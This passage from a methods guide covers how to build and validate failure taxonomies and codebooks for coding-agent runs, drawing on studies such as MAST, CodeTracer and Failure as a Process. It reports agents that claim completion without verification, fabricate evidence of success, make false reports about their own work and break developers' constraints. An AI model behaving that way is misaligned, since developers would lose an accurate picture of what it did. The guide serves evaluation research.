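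Cemri and colleagues then tested whether people could apply the list consistently. In each of three rounds, three experts independently labelled five runs drawn at random from the original collection. They discussed every disagreement, which took about ten hours in all, and reworded, added, merged or removed failure modes. Cohen's kappa averaged 0.88 in the final rounds. Experts then applied the finished definitions to runs from two systems and two benchmarks that had not been used to derive the modes, and reached a kappa of 0.79. A language model later applied the modes to 1,642 runs.

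Fifteen runs are enough to improve definitions, because each disagreement exposes an unclear boundary, but they are weak evidence of how well the finished definitions work. The wording changed between rounds, so the three experts may have applied the final version to as few as five runs. Even if they had agreed completely on all five, the long-run rate of complete agreement could be as low as 55%, at 95% confidence (0.55^5 is about 0.05). The experts had also spent hours settling what the words meant, and the written definitions may not capture all of that understanding.

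Rare modes are a bigger problem. Withheld information made up 0.85% of the failures in the 1,642 runs. Fifteen runs may well contain no example of it, and then a high kappa is no evidence that reviewers can recognise it.

The 0.79 is better evidence because the systems were new and the definitions stayed fixed. But the published set has only 21 human-labelled runs, which leaves six for this round. Agreement also can't show that MAST is complete, and Cemri and colleagues don't claim it is.

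### Starting from an existing taxonomy

Adopting a published list of categories saves weeks of reading and lets a team compare its results with earlier ones. It works best when the categories describe something that hasn't changed since the list was published. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines how coding agents repair slow software and sorts 1,613 fixes by root causes from a 2023 study by Zhao and colleagues. Those causes still apply because repeated computation or a badly chosen data structure slows a program in the same way regardless of who repairs it.

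Categories for the failures of the agents themselves are harder to carry over. Li and colleagues mapped their 65 failure types onto MAST's 14 modes and found that 63% of the failures they collected from GitHub belonged to types without a counterpart. Much of this mismatch comes from a difference in scope, because nearly half of the GitHub failures came from faults outside the agent, such as an unavailable online service. Deciding whether a failure fits a category also takes judgement. When Li and colleagues inspected 50 of the GitHub failures one by one, they found 39 that fit none of MAST's modes, compared with 33 under the mapping. The two methods agreed on only 36 of the 50.

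A borrowed list can also distract reviewers from the failures that are common in their own runs. An early taxonomy for Jarmak's agent experiments left out the failure modes that dominated the runs, although published taxonomies covered related ones. Jarmak then rebuilt it from the runs. The published data contain no labels, so nobody else can check the counts.

Most teams are better off starting with a few likely categories and one called "other", then revising the list as they read the runs. Li and colleagues derived their first codebook from 397 failures described in research papers and then applied it to 1,196 failures from GitHub. They added a type only when several GitHub records showed a recurring mechanism that no existing type covered.

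Tang and colleagues used a similar method, which they call abductive. They moved back and forth between provisional categories and the material. Two researchers independently labelled 100 problems without a fixed list and reconciled their labels into a codebook. A language model then applied the codebook to all the problems, and the researchers read ten from each subcategory, paying special attention to "other". In the second round, they clarified or renamed four subcategories. In the third, they merged "inconsistent instruction", which covered 0.11% of problems, into "underspecified instruction". In the final results, 0.34% of problems had "other" as their form.

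A small "other" category is reassuring only if reviewers don't force cases that don't fit into the named categories. The model did the sorting, so the ten-problem checks were the main protection against this. If a tenth of the problems in a subcategory were misclassified, a random check of ten would miss all of them 35% of the time.

### When to stop reading

Teams usually stop at *saturation*, the point where further runs add no new categories. Cemri and colleagues and Tang and colleagues both report reaching it. Saturation is stronger evidence that the categories are complete when more runs have passed without a new one. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026), a review of how software collaboration is changing, describes a search that followed links until two consecutive documents added nothing. If one document in five still contained something new, two in a row would add nothing 64%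 of the time. The review also used 32 web searches, so it did not rely on this rule alone.

Kawakoya, Shioji and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-Initiative Mining of Root-Cause Analyses into Audit Priors for C/C++ Vulnerability Hunting*, used a stricter rule for a taxonomy of security flaws, requiring two consecutive batches of at least 20 cases with no new top-level category. Their first 32 cases produced ten patterns, the next 60 produced three more, and the last 81 produced none. Even this rule can miss categories. After two batches of 20 randomly chosen runs with no new category, the unseen categories could together cover up to about 7% of runs, at 95% confidence.

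That calculation assumes a random reading order. Kawakoya and colleagues took their first 32 cases from 32 different project set-ups, so they saw a lot of variety early. Of the 39 labels they eventually used for where flaws occur, 38 were present from the start. Someone who read the same cases project by project would probably have gone through long stretches with nothing new and could have stopped during one. The team in the invented example should therefore shuffle its 120 runs instead of reading them agent by agent. Afterwards, a computer can reshuffle the notes many times and record when the last new category appears each time. If it often appears near the end, the team should keep reading.

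Kawakoya and colleagues assigned new cases to existing categories by default and added a category only after cases repeatedly failed to fit. This habit keeps a list short, but it also makes reviewers reach saturation sooner, because people who are reluctant to add categories will soon stop adding them.

No reading order can reveal failures from agents or tasks the team left out. Saturation is also temporary, because agents change. Tang and colleagues found that problems became less frequent over time, but violations of developers' constraints and false reports made up a growing share of them.

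#### Estimating what is still missing

Kawakoya and colleagues backed up their stopping rule with two statistics that ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. Good–Turing coverage estimates the share of all cases that belong to categories already seen:

C = 1 − f₁/N

Here N is the number of cases read and f₁ is the number of categories that have appeared exactly once. If any one of the N cases had been read last, it would have introduced a new category only if no other case shared its category. This is true of f₁ of the N cases.

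Suppose four categories appeared only once in the invented reading of 120 runs, with one category per run. Coverage is 1 − 4/120, or 96.7%, so about 3.3% of further runs should have a new category. But this estimate assumes equal numbers of runs from each agent. If all four categories came from agent A, then 4 of A's 40 runs, or 10%, had a category that no other run shared. Agent A accounts for 60% of all failed runs, so weighting the agents by their share of failed runs gives an estimate of 6%, almost twice as high.

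The other statistic, Chao1, estimates the total number of categories, including those nobody has seen:

Ŝ = S + f₁²/(2f₂)

S is the number of categories seen so far, and f₂ is the number that have appeared exactly twice. Kawakoya and colleagues required coverage above 95% and an estimate of less than one missing category. Their 13 flaw patterns met both conditions, with 99.4% coverage and an estimated total of 13.5. Their 16 labels for data structures had 98.9% coverage but failed the second condition, because two labels had appeared only once and the estimated total was 18. A list can cover nearly every case and still lack several rare categories, which matters if one of them is dangerous.

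The hypothetical team would meet the 95% standard on the unweighted figure but not on the weighted one. Merging the four single-run categories into "other" would raise coverage to 100% without anyone reading another run, and the team might not notice that this had made the result misleading. It should therefore calculate both statistics before merging any categories. Repeated runs of one task can also inflate coverage, because a failure seen in only one task may be counted several times. Counting the tasks in which a category appears, rather than the runs, avoids this.

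### How the evidence shapes the categories

These statistics can only estimate what more of the same material would reveal. Researchers who read other kinds of evidence produce noticeably different lists of failure categories.

| Study | Evidence | What counts as a failure | Largest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cemri and colleagues | Multi-agent systems on benchmark tasks | The system misses the task's objective | Repeated steps, 15.7% of failures |
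| Tang and colleagues | Developers' sessions with coding agents | The developer corrects the agent or objects | Breaking an explicit constraint, 38.3% of problems |
| Li and colleagues (GitHub part) | Public issue reports and pull requests | The public record describes a fault | External tool or service failure, 26.3% of failures |

Tang and colleagues collected 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories and used a language model to extract 16,118 problems from them. Broken constraints were the most common form, followed by misreading what the developer wanted (27.0%), false reports about the agent's own work (22.6%), and faulty code (17.8%). A problem could have more than one form. A benchmark would be unlikely to produce this order, because its task text is fixed, nobody objects halfway through, and a patch can pass all the tests even if the agent ignored a request to keep the change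 small.

The sessions also have gaps, because a developer who quietly discards the agent's work or repairs it by hand leaves no objection to find. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) points out that the study catches reporting errors only when developers correct the agent or push back. The study would therefore miss an unverified completion whenever the developer believed the agent. Tang and colleagues also shortened long agent turns to fit long sessions into the model's input, but kept every developer message in full. The extraction therefore had more evidence of what developers wanted than of what agents did, which probably favoured categories about instructions.

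Li and colleagues offer the clearest comparison because they applied one taxonomy to both GitHub records and research papers. Failures of external tools and services made up 26.3% of the GitHub records but 2.8% of those from papers. Planning failures made up 0.7% of the GitHub records and 8.1% of those from papers. Part of the difference may come from the GitHub search queries, which included words such as "crash", "timeout" and "wrong tool" that people seldom use to describe a poor plan. Li and colleagues treat the contrast as a difference in which failures each source makes visible. Their study covers many kinds of agents, so the percentages don't describe coding agents in particular.

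The choice of tasks has the same effect within benchmarks. *CrossSWE* (2026) tests agents on changes that span several repositories, and inconsistency between repositories is the most common cause of failure, accounting for 44.2% of failed runs for GPT and 29.2% for DeepSeek. In a benchmark with one repository per task, that category would be empty. DAPLab's *9 critical failure patterns of coding agents* (2026) draws on tests of five coding tools and includes repeated code, which can still pass tests. *From Correctness to Collaboration* (Shi, 2026) uses 91 sets of rules that developers had written for their agents and produces a list of desirable behaviours instead of failures.

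A team should therefore choose runs for its first reading that suit the question it wants to answer. The invented team wants to explain failures on a benchmark, so it should read benchmark runs. If it wanted to know what frustrates users, it would also have to read real sessions, and would probably add categories for ignored instructions and unrequested changes.

### How many categories reviewers can handle

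Jarmak suggests five to ten themes. Tang and colleagues ended with seven forms and seven causes, MAST has 14 modes, and Li and colleagues have 65 types in 16 families. None of these researchers tested lists of different lengths on the same runs, so there is no established limit on the number of categories for agent failures. The closest evidence is from Vetro' and colleagues, who found that reviewers agreed less when they sorted software defects into finer classes.

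Long lists of categories can work if reviewers have time to learn them. In a pilot, Li and colleagues measured a kappa of only about 0.3 to 0.4, largely because boundaries were unclear and reviewers interpreted the finer distinctions differently. After they revised the codebook and wrote firmer boundary rules, two people working independently reached 0.65 for failure type on 150 GitHub failures and 0.72 on 80 from research papers. The second reviewer had 14 years of experience in computer science and had practised on separate material. Reviewers could choose a general type instead of guessing when the evidence didn't support a specific one.

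The sample size also limits how many categories are useful. If the hypothetical team's 300 runs were spread evenly over 65 categories, each would get fewer than five. Real failures cluster in a few categories, so most of the others would have one run or none, which is far too few to compare agents.

A two-level list solves much of this. Reviewers choose from perhaps eight broad categories and add a subcategory if the trajectory supports one. The team reports the broad categories for each agent and uses the subcategories to decide what to repair. In the invented example, "tests did not start", "ran the wrong tests" and "tested too early" could all remain as subcategories of unverified completion. A rare but serious failure, such as deleting a user's files, deserves its own broad category even if it occurs in only one run, because merging it into a larger group would hide it from readers who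 see only the main results.

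## Writing the codebook

Two reviewers can both know the term "incomplete change" and still disagree about which runs it covers. A codebook needs an entry for each category and general rules for problems that can come up in any run, such as which error to label when there are several.

### The parts of an entry

In 1998, MacQueen, McLellan-Lemal and Kay described a structured codebook for teams that analyse texts together and explained how its features can improve agreement. The reading notes *Team Based Qualitative Analysis-Macqueen* list six parts for each entry: the label's name, a brief definition, a full definition, when to use it, when not to use it, and examples.

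Reviewers of agent runs benefit from two additions to this format. The first is a line stating the evidence they must find before using the label, so that a second person can check the same steps. The second is a borderline example alongside the clear one, because a clear example doesn't help with the runs that people disagree about. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of the mistakes language models make when repairing Java programs, includes required evidence and corner cases in its codebook.

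Here is a complete entry from the invented team's codebook.

| Part | Unverified completion (invented entry) |
|---|---|
| Short definition | The agent declares the task done without running a check that exercises its change. |
| Full definition | The agent's closing message presents the task as complete. After its last edit to executable code, the agent ran nothing that executed the changed code and showed a result. |
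| When to use | The tests did not start, they covered other code, or the agent edited the code again after testing it. |
| When not to use | The agent's check ran the changed code but missed the fault: label the fault. The agent said that it could not test the change: label the fault. An ordinary check would not have exposed the fault: label the fault. Time ran out before a closing message: label the earlier error and record the timeout. |
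| Required evidence | The step number of the last edit, the claim in the closing message, every check between the two, and the result when the reviewer tries an ordinary check on the patch. |
| Clear example | The test command stops because a setting is missing, and the agent announces that the bug is fixed. |
| Borderline example | The relevant tests pass, and the agent then rewords a comment. The earlier check still counts, so this label does not apply. |

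An "ordinary check" means trying the behaviour described in the task text or running the project's existing tests for the changed file. Without this limit, reviewers could always imagine a check that would have caught the fault.

Yes-or-no questions can make a codebook entry easier to apply. In *AGENTRX*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) labelled 170 failed runs from 11 settings, including customer service, cloud-service incidents and software development. They wrote three or four such questions for each of their nine categories. For "invalid invocation", a badly formed request to a tool, a reviewer checks that the agent made a specific request and that the tool reported an error in the request's form. The other two questions rule out network faults and blocked access, which have their own categories.

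The questions in a codebook entry have to match its definition. Barke and colleagues define "invention of new information" broadly enough to include leaving out relevant facts, but one of the questions is whether the claim was absent from all the evidence the agent had. An omitted fact was usually in that evidence, so a reviewer who follows the definition would apply the label, while one who follows the questions would not. Trying each entry on a few runs before anyone else uses it will expose many contradictions of this kind.

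### Three invented runs

In the first run, the agent is asked to fix a calendar program that shows the wrong weekday for dates before 1970. It edits the conversion function at step 14. At step 15 it starts the tests, which stop because a package is missing, and at step 16 it reports that the bug is fixed. The reviewer applies the patch, enters the date from the bug report, still gets the wrong weekday, and classifies the failure as unverified completion.

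In the second run, the agent's task is to make a command-line tool ignore blank lines in its input. At step 20 the agent changes the code that reads files, and at step 21 it runs the tool on the bug report's example file and gets the right result. The hidden test sends text to the tool without using a file, and the tool fails. The agent did run its changed code, so the reviewer labels the run "incomplete change".

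The third run is borderline. A program crashes when it exports a report with an empty cell to a spreadsheet. The agent adds a condition at step 22 and runs the export tests at step 23. Eleven pass and one is skipped because the spreadsheet library isn't installed, but the agent reports that all the tests pass. The skipped test is the only one that calls the changed function, so nothing executed the changed code. When the reviewer installs the library and exports a report with an empty cell, the program still crashes. Under the full definition, this is also unverified completion. One reviewer might still accept the tests as a check, since the agent chose the right ones, ran them after its last edit and saw no failure. The team should therefore add the run to the entry as a second borderline example.

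### Rules for every run

#### One label or several

Giving each run exactly one label makes the percentages add up to 100 and agreement simple to calculate, but it can make a behaviour look rarer than it is. *Failure as a Process* labels each failed run with the behaviour that took up most of the steps after recovery became impossible. Under this rule, 15% of failed runs are labelled as the agent claiming success with fabricated evidence, but fabrication appears in 26% of them.

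Assigning only one category to each run loses the most information when runs are long. Barke and colleagues assigned one category to each run but also listed every failure. They found 295 failures in 44 runs of Magentic-One, a system of several agents for web and file tasks, or nearly seven per run, but only 52 in the 39 customer-service runs. Listing every failure takes time, and their reviewers spent an average of 20 to 24 minutes on each run.

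A practical compromise is to give each run one main label, which is used for the published percentages, and optional secondary labels for other errors. The codebook should state whether reviewers must look for secondary errors. If some reviewers search for them and others note only those they happen to see, the counts will depend on who reviewed each run.

#### Which category comes first

Two categories can fit the same error. In one run from *Failure as a Process*, an agent tries to create a folder with `sudo`, a program that grants administrator rights, and gets the message that `sudo` was not found. The program isn't installed, but the agent concludes that it lacks permission and creates the folder in the wrong place. The study labels this a "false premise", an unverified assumption the agent acted on. It would also fit the study's category "output misreading", which covers misinterpreted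 error messages.

One solution is to write an exclusion into each of the two entries, as Barke and colleagues do for tool errors. Another is an order of precedence, in which the reviewer goes down a fixed list and stops at the first category that fits. An order is quicker to write and always produces an answer, but the overlapping cases all go to the categories near the top, which then look more common. Specific categories should therefore come before general ones. In the `sudo` example, "output misreading" would come first, and "false premise" would cover assumptions that did not come from a message. The team should publish the order with the results, since a different order would give different percentages.

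#### When the evidence is insufficient

Reviewers need two options besides the named categories. "Other" is for runs in which they can see what went wrong but no category describes it, and "insufficient evidence" is for runs in which they can't tell what went wrong, for instance because part of the trajectory is missing. The team needs to add a category if many runs fall under "other", and to keep better records if many fall under "insufficient evidence". Barke and colleagues have only one such option, "inconclusive", which is in effect an "other" category because it is for runs that clearly fit none of the nine categories and requires a new category name.

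In *CodeTracer*, reviewers mark an ambiguous step, such as a partly correct patch, as incorrect and note the ambiguity. This default helps reviewers agree, but it counts every doubtful step against the agent. A team that uses it should count the notes and report how much the results would change if the doubtful steps were marked correct.

#### When the task or test is at fault

*CodeTracer* excluded runs with misconfigured environments or corrupted task files before anyone labelled them. This filter removed 825 of 6,109 runs, but it would not catch a test that requires something missing from the task description.

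A label's name should make clear who was at fault. A third of the customer-service failures in Barke and colleagues' study have the label "under-specified user intent", which sounds like the user's mistake. However, the label applies only if the agent went ahead without the missing information or failed to ask for it. The agent could have asked a simulated user. In most coding benchmarks the agent has nobody to ask, so the same label would often describe a defective task.

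The invented codebook uses both a flag and a label. The reviewer flags any run in which a failed test required more than the task text did. If this is true of every failed test, the run's main label is "faulty task or test". If the run also failed a fair test, the reviewer labels the agent's error and keeps the flag. The team can then report results with and without the flagged runs.

### Which of several errors to label

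The hardest rule concerns runs with more than one error. Barke and colleagues, *CodeTracer* and *Failure as a Process* offer three approaches.

Barke and colleagues' reviewers read each run forward and mark every failure, including those the agent later repairs. They then choose the earliest failure in the causal chain from which the agent does not recover. In one run, a web-browsing agent could not open a document at step 3, and an earlier dataset called Who&When had marked that step as the failure. But the system then passed the job to a file-reading agent, which downloaded the document and, at step 33, tried to open it at an address that did not exist. Barke and colleagues chose step 33 because the system had found a way around the first problem.

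*CodeTracer*'s reviewers work backward from the failed test. They find the step that produced the error, then look for the earlier decision that led to that step. They stop when the preceding steps contain no error or the cause has nothing to do with the agent's earlier decisions. They label the earliest decision in the chain. If several stages of the work contain such errors, they attribute the failure to the earliest stage.

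In *Failure as a Process*, reviewers mark three points instead of one. The first is the decisive error, which they judge in light of the whole run. The second is the *lock-in*, after which the agent never recovers. The third is the earliest observable sign that something is wrong, though some runs never show one.

#### The three approaches on one run

*Failure as a Process* describes a run in which GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, the agent tried to enter the repository's folder. The command did not move it there, but because nothing was printed, the agent assumed the command had worked. At step 6, it tried to set up a branch, a separate line of work in the repository, and again saw no error. It spent steps 7 to 22 writing pages in the wrong folder. At step 23, it tried to save the finished site to the repository and discovered that it was not inside a repository.

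The study places the decisive error at step 2, the lock-in at step 6 and the first sign at step 23. Reviewers using either of the other approaches would also choose step 2, because it is the earliest failure that the agent never repaired and the step they would reach by tracing the chain back from the missing site.

A different ending would separate them. Suppose the agent had found the repository after step 23 and copied the pages into it at step 24, but had forgotten the folder that controls the site's appearance. It then declared the task done, and a test failed because that folder was missing.

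| Approach | Actual run | With the invented ending |
|---|---|---|
| Barke and colleagues: earliest failure without recovery | Step 2 | Step 24 |
| *CodeTracer*: trace back from the failed test | Step 2 | Step 2 |
| *Failure as a Process*: decisive error | Step 2 | Step 24 |
| *Failure as a Process*: lock-in | Step 6 | Step 24 |
| *Failure as a Process*: first observable sign | Step 23 | None |

With the new ending, the agent has recovered from being in the wrong folder, so a reviewer following Barke and colleagues would label the incomplete copy at step 24. A reviewer who follows *CodeTracer*'s chain literally would trace the failure back past the copy to the mistake at step 2, since that mistake is the only reason the agent had to copy the pages. Step 2 is more useful for preventing the whole episode, but step 24 better explains the missing folder, because the run would have succeeded if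 the agent had copied the pages carefully.

The first observable sign of a failure is a poor basis for its label, because it is often a consequence of an earlier error. Across the failed runs in *Failure as a Process*, the median decisive error came at step 7 and the median first sign at about step 16. The first sign is still worth recording because it shows when the agent could have noticed the problem.

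Lock-in is difficult to assign to a particular step. Nobody observed a recovery after step 2 of the actual run either, so choosing step 6 requires a judgement that the agent had by then committed to the wrong folder. Lock-in also doesn't mean that recovery was impossible, and the study doesn't claim that it does. If the agent had copied everything correctly at step 24 and passed, there would have been no lock-in, even though the first 23 steps would have been the same. Barke and colleagues use both "does not recover" and "unrecoverable". A codebook should use "does not recover", because reviewers can see whether an agent recovered but can only guess whether it could have.

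The published agreement figures don't show which approach is easiest to apply. *CodeTracer* reports a kappa of 0.73 for the choice of step, on a random 15% of its runs. Barke and colleagues report an average of 0.89 between pairs of reviewers on 30 runs, all from the three settings in which they had developed their categories. In *Failure as a Process*, kappa ranged from 0.78 to 0.94 across labels, but both reviewers started from the same model-written draft, which may have brought their answers closer together.

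#### The invented team's rule

All three approaches would label the Django run "incomplete change", because the agent never went back to the overlooked pattern. As the first reading showed, always labelling the original error would almost eliminate unverified completion from the results.

The opposite rule, to use the label whenever a check is missing, would be just as unhelpful. Nearly all the sampled failures in CUA-SWE had gaps in the agent's checking, so almost all of them would get the same label.

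The invented team wants to know which failures its agents could have caught before finishing. Its reviewers follow these steps in order:

1. Compare each failed test with the task text. If all of them go beyond it, choose "faulty task or test".
2. If the record is too incomplete to explain the failure, choose "insufficient evidence".
3. Find the earliest error in the causal chain from which the agent did not recover.
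4. If the agent then declared the task done without running its changed code, try an ordinary check on the patch. If the check exposes the fault, choose "unverified completion" and record the error from step 3 as a secondary label.
5. Otherwise, label the error from step 3. If two categories fit, choose the one that comes first in the codebook. If none fits, choose "other".

In the Django run, testing both patterns with a username that ends in a line break exposes the fault, so the main label is "unverified completion" and the secondary label is "incomplete change". If the reviewer's check had found nothing wrong, "incomplete change" would have been the main label.

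Step 4 requires reviewers to run the program. This takes longer than reading, but it lets them see what a check would have found instead of guessing. A team that wants to know why agents write faulty patches should leave step 4 out. The secondary labels preserve the original errors, so other researchers can recount the same runs without step 4.

### Describing what reviewers can see

Reviewers agree more easily on what an agent did than on what it understood. The definition of unverified completion therefore refers to edits, commands and a closing message. A category called "overconfidence" might cover many of the same runs, but to apply it, reviewers would have to infer the agent's state of mind.

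Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, used categories of the first kind to classify the errors of language models that judge whether an agent operating a phone has completed its task. They collected cases in which at least four of five judging methods were wrong, and two people independently sorted 30 of these cases into seven categories. One category, "partial completion", covers cases in which the agent met only some of the requirements and the judge overlooked the rest. The two people agreed on 29 of the 30 cases (a kappa of 0.957), which Wang, Gu and colleagues attribute to defining the categories by concrete, observable behaviour.

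The task was easier than choosing among seven categories, because both people knew whether the agent had really succeeded. Four categories apply only when the judge missed a success and three only when it accepted a failure, so each choice was between three or four options. Even so, kappa was 0.924 for the 20 accepted failures alone. With only 30 cases, the long-run rate of agreement could be as low as 83%, at 95% confidence.

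The one disagreement was between "surface UI match", where the screen only looks right, and "constraint violation", where the judge misses a specific requirement. In the published example of a surface match, the agent opens a page of flights without identifying the cheapest. In the example of a constraint violation, it opens a parking lot from the search results, and no judge checks whether it is the nearest. The judges overlooked much the same thing in both. A codebook needs a rule for cases that fit two categories, even when the categories are observable.

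In a study by Cai and colleagues, two people labelled "repair hallucinations", which are faults in a model's final patch, and "understanding hallucinations", which are errors in the material the model produced along the way. Their initial kappa was 0.82 for the first kind and 0.49 for the second. Both kinds were visible in the model's output. The understanding hallucinations were wrong predictions about which lines of a program would run and faulty tests that the model had written, so labelling them did not require guessing what the model was thinking.

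Cai and colleagues don't explain the gap, but their categories suggest some reasons. Reviewers could label a patch by comparing it with the developer's own repair, but for a faulty test they often had to work out why it had missed the bug. Fifty-six of the model-written tests passed on both the broken and the repaired program because they never reached the faulty code, reached it without the conditions that trigger the bug, or checked the result too loosely. These three categories produce the same outcome, so the reviewer has to trace the program to tell them apart. A wrong prediction about which lines would run could also have several labels, which gave the reviewers more ways to disagree. Both reviewers made their first notes before the codebook existed, so neither kappa measures how well its finished definitions work.

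Tang and colleagues provide better evidence for preferring visible behaviour. Their two reviewers labelled the same problems by form and by cause, and agreed more often on the form.

Causes still matter to anyone who wants to improve an agent, and reviewers can record them if the codebook specifies what counts as evidence. *Failure as a Process* has a category called "knowledge gap" for agents that lack the necessary knowledge of a subject or tool. A reviewer can't observe missing knowledge, but can see that an agent called a function that doesn't exist, got an error and tried three more invented names. A reviewer can also see a mistaken belief if the agent wrote it down, as when the agent concluded from the `sudo` message that it lacked permission. If the trajectory contains no such evidence, the reviewer should label the behaviour and leave the cause blank.

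## Testing, revising and freezing the codebook

The people who write a codebook know what they meant, so they are poor judges of whether it is clear. To test its clarity, a team has two reviewers label the same runs separately and studies where their labels differ.

### One round of testing

Reviewers first train by reading the codebook and labeling a few runs together, discussing each choice. These can be runs from the first reading, because the training runs won't count in the results.

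In the invented example, the team then draws a pilot set of 60 failed runs, 20 from each agent, from the 1,580 it has not yet sampled or read. The two reviewers label the runs independently and agree on 45 (75%). The team can't tell from that percentage what to fix, so it lists the 15 disagreements by the pair of labels the reviewers chose.

| Labels the two reviewers chose (invented) | Runs |
|---|---|
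| Unverified completion and incomplete change | 8 |
| Incomplete change and wrong location | 3 |
| Incomplete change and faulty task or test | 2 |
| Two other pairs, one run each | 2 |

In seven of the eight runs in the first row, the first reviewer chose "unverified completion" and the second chose "incomplete change". Careless mistakes would be less one-sided, so the reviewers are probably interpreting a rule differently.

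One of the runs shows which rule is at fault. The task asks for a new option on the command line and in the settings file. The agent adds it only to the command line, checks nothing and declares the task done. The codebook requires reviewers to make an ordinary check. The second reviewer tried only the command line, found that it worked, and labelled the missing change. The first reviewer also tried the settings file, saw the fault, and chose "unverified completion". The team adds a sentence telling reviewers to try every behaviour the task asks for, changes the version number from 1.0 to 1.1, and notes which runs prompted the change.

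The team then tests version 1.1 on 60 new runs. The reviewers agree on 52 of them (87%), up from 75%, and they disagree over the troublesome pair only once, down from eight times. With so few runs, the rise in overall agreement could be chance, but the drop in disagreements over that pair suggests that the new sentence works. Agent C now has only 20 unread failed runs, enough for one more pilot of this size, so the team should fix as many rules as it can in each round.

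Reviewers who didn't help write the codebook are especially useful in a pilot. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (2026), a study of the proof people must supply for paid tasks advertised online, recruited two new reviewers to try a revised codebook. The pilot exposed missing definitions, several of which the new reviewers pointed out.

### Why a retest needs new runs

Agreement rises when the same reviewers relabel runs they have already discussed, because they remember what they decided. It also rises because the amended rule was written with those runs in mind and so probably fits them better than it fits others.

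In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails* (2026), two reviewers each made about 8,800 separate judgements on 20 records of research agents at work. Their kappa was 0.83 before they compared results. They then discussed every disagreement until none remained, so the agreement of 1.0 that the paper reports shows only that they finished the discussion.

The effect is harder to see when reviewers label again after a discussion. *Locating acts of mechanistic reasoning in student team conversations* (2026) reports higher agreement in nearly every category after two reviewers discussed their differences and improved the codebook. All the material came from students working on one problem, and the researchers acknowledge that a new problem would have been a better test.

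*AI-Assisted Help-Seeking Trajectories in Programming Education from an SRL-Informed Perspective* (2026) used separate samples of students' prompts to an AI system to draft and test its labels. Two researchers drafted the labels from about 30% of the prompts, tried them on another 5%, and revised them. They then measured agreement on a further 10% and got a kappa of 0.88.

Hua (2026), in *Beyond the Agent Harness*, also tested a codebook on new cases. The codebook is used to trace failures in an automated software pipeline to their source, such as the agent's own tools, the program that coordinates many agents, or the machines they run on. Hua froze version 1.0 and had two instances of a language model separately label 46 new cases. For the 20 cases that were failures, the instances recorded where the defect began, which safeguard missed it and where the remedy was made. Agreement between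 the two instances on these three questions, measured by kappa, was between 0.86 and 0.93.

The test also exposed contradictions between rules. Hua resolved them in version 1.1 and had two fresh instances label the same cases, but does not count this as validation because those cases had shaped the new rules. Agreement was slightly lower in this second round, with kappa between 0.78 and 0.93. The fresh instances had not taken part in any discussion, so discussion could not have inflated their agreement. But with only 20 failures, one or two labels could account for the drop.

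Hua's results also show that reviewers can agree without explaining much about a failure. In half of the 60 comparisons on failures, both instances answered either that the record did not settle the question or that it showed no fix. They agreed in 26 of the 28 comparisons where both gave a definite answer. A team should therefore recalculate agreement without the runs that both reviewers labelled "insufficient evidence".

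### What a kappa of 0.91 covered

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* reports that agreement improved greatly between two rounds of labelling. Two researchers independently chose the main reason each of 50 pull requests was rejected, with a kappa of 0.55. They discussed all the disagreements, refined the categories and added a top-level group called "agentic" for agents that ignored reviewers' instructions and changes that raised licensing problems. They then labelled 50 more pull requests and reported a kappa of 0.91 "across all 100".

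This figure combines the new pull requests with the 50 the researchers had already discussed, and it almost certainly uses labels they revised after that discussion. Given how often each reason occurs in the final results, a kappa of 0.55 means about 17 disagreements in 50 pull requests, while 0.91 means about seven in 100. The original labels for the first 50 therefore contained too many disagreements to give a combined kappa of 0.91, unless the researchers calculated the two figures at different levels of detail.

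The paper gives no separate kappa for the 50 new pull requests, but the total of seven disagreements sets a rough minimum. If the revised labels for the first 50 matched completely, all seven disagreements were in the second 50, and kappa there was about 0.82. If some were in the first 50, kappa for the second 50 was higher. The refined categories therefore probably worked well on new material, but 0.82 is a safer figure to quote than 0.91, and with 50 items it could be off by more than 0.1.

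The new category accounts for little of the improvement, since it contains only 13 of the 562 pull requests in the final results (about 2%). Most of the improvement must have come from clearer boundaries between the other categories, or from what the two researchers learned by talking to each other.

Each researcher then labelled another 250 pull requests alone. As a result, 500 of the 600 have a label from only one person, and the researchers did not later label any of the same pull requests to check whether they still agreed.

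By the time of the analysis, 38 of the 600 pull requests had been deleted or archived, so the researchers could not categorise them. The published percentages still use 600 as the total. For example, the study reports that 228 pull requests, or 38%, closed without meaningful human review. That is 41% of the 562 categorised pull requests, and the true share of the 600 could be as high as 44% if all the missing ones closed the same way. A team can avoid this problem by saving a copy of every run before labelling begins.

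### Repeated rounds and pass marks

More rounds of revision don't make the final kappa more trustworthy if they reuse the same material. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) sorted the failures of agents that carry out whole research projects into 45 patterns. Three experts independently labelled a stratified sample of 50 of the 800 runs. They added, merged and clarified patterns over five rounds, and kappa reached 0.85 in the last round.

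Fei and colleagues describe only one sample of 50 runs and don't mention drawing new ones for later rounds. If the experts relabelled the same 50 each time, the 0.85 mainly shows that they came to agree about those runs. If they split the sample into five batches, the last round had only about ten runs.

The experts found it easier to settle failures that leave concrete evidence, such as code that contradicts the agent's report, than those that require judging the agent's reasoning, such as getting stuck on one hypothesis. Fei and colleagues treat the second kind as less certain but publish no separate agreement figures for the two kinds, so readers can't tell from the overall figure how large the difference is.

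Setting a minimum agreement score for each category prevents high agreement on some categories from masking low agreement on others, and setting it in advance stops a team from lowering its standard after seeing the results. In *Methodological Harness in Agentic Software Engineering*, Díaz, Pérez and Gil-Borrás (2026) studied the files in which developers leave standing instructions for coding agents. Two reviewers recorded which of eight kinds of content each project's files contained, and each category needed a kappa of at least 0.60. If a category fell short, the researchers would amend the codebook, raise its version number, freeze it and test it on different projects. They would drop a category that failed again.

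Four of the eight categories failed the first round.

| Category | Kappa, first 30 projects | Kappa, second 30 projects |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements that any change must satisfy | 0.26 | 0.61 |
| When the agent must stop and ask a human | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| What the agent may do without approval | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| Substantial step-by-step instructions | 0.42 | 0.68 |

The second round appears to have used new projects. The procedure calls for a different block, and the projects named in a note on corrections are numbered between 31 and 57, which fits a second set of 30. The last row is not a direct comparison, because in the second round the researchers derived that category from another label with three options.

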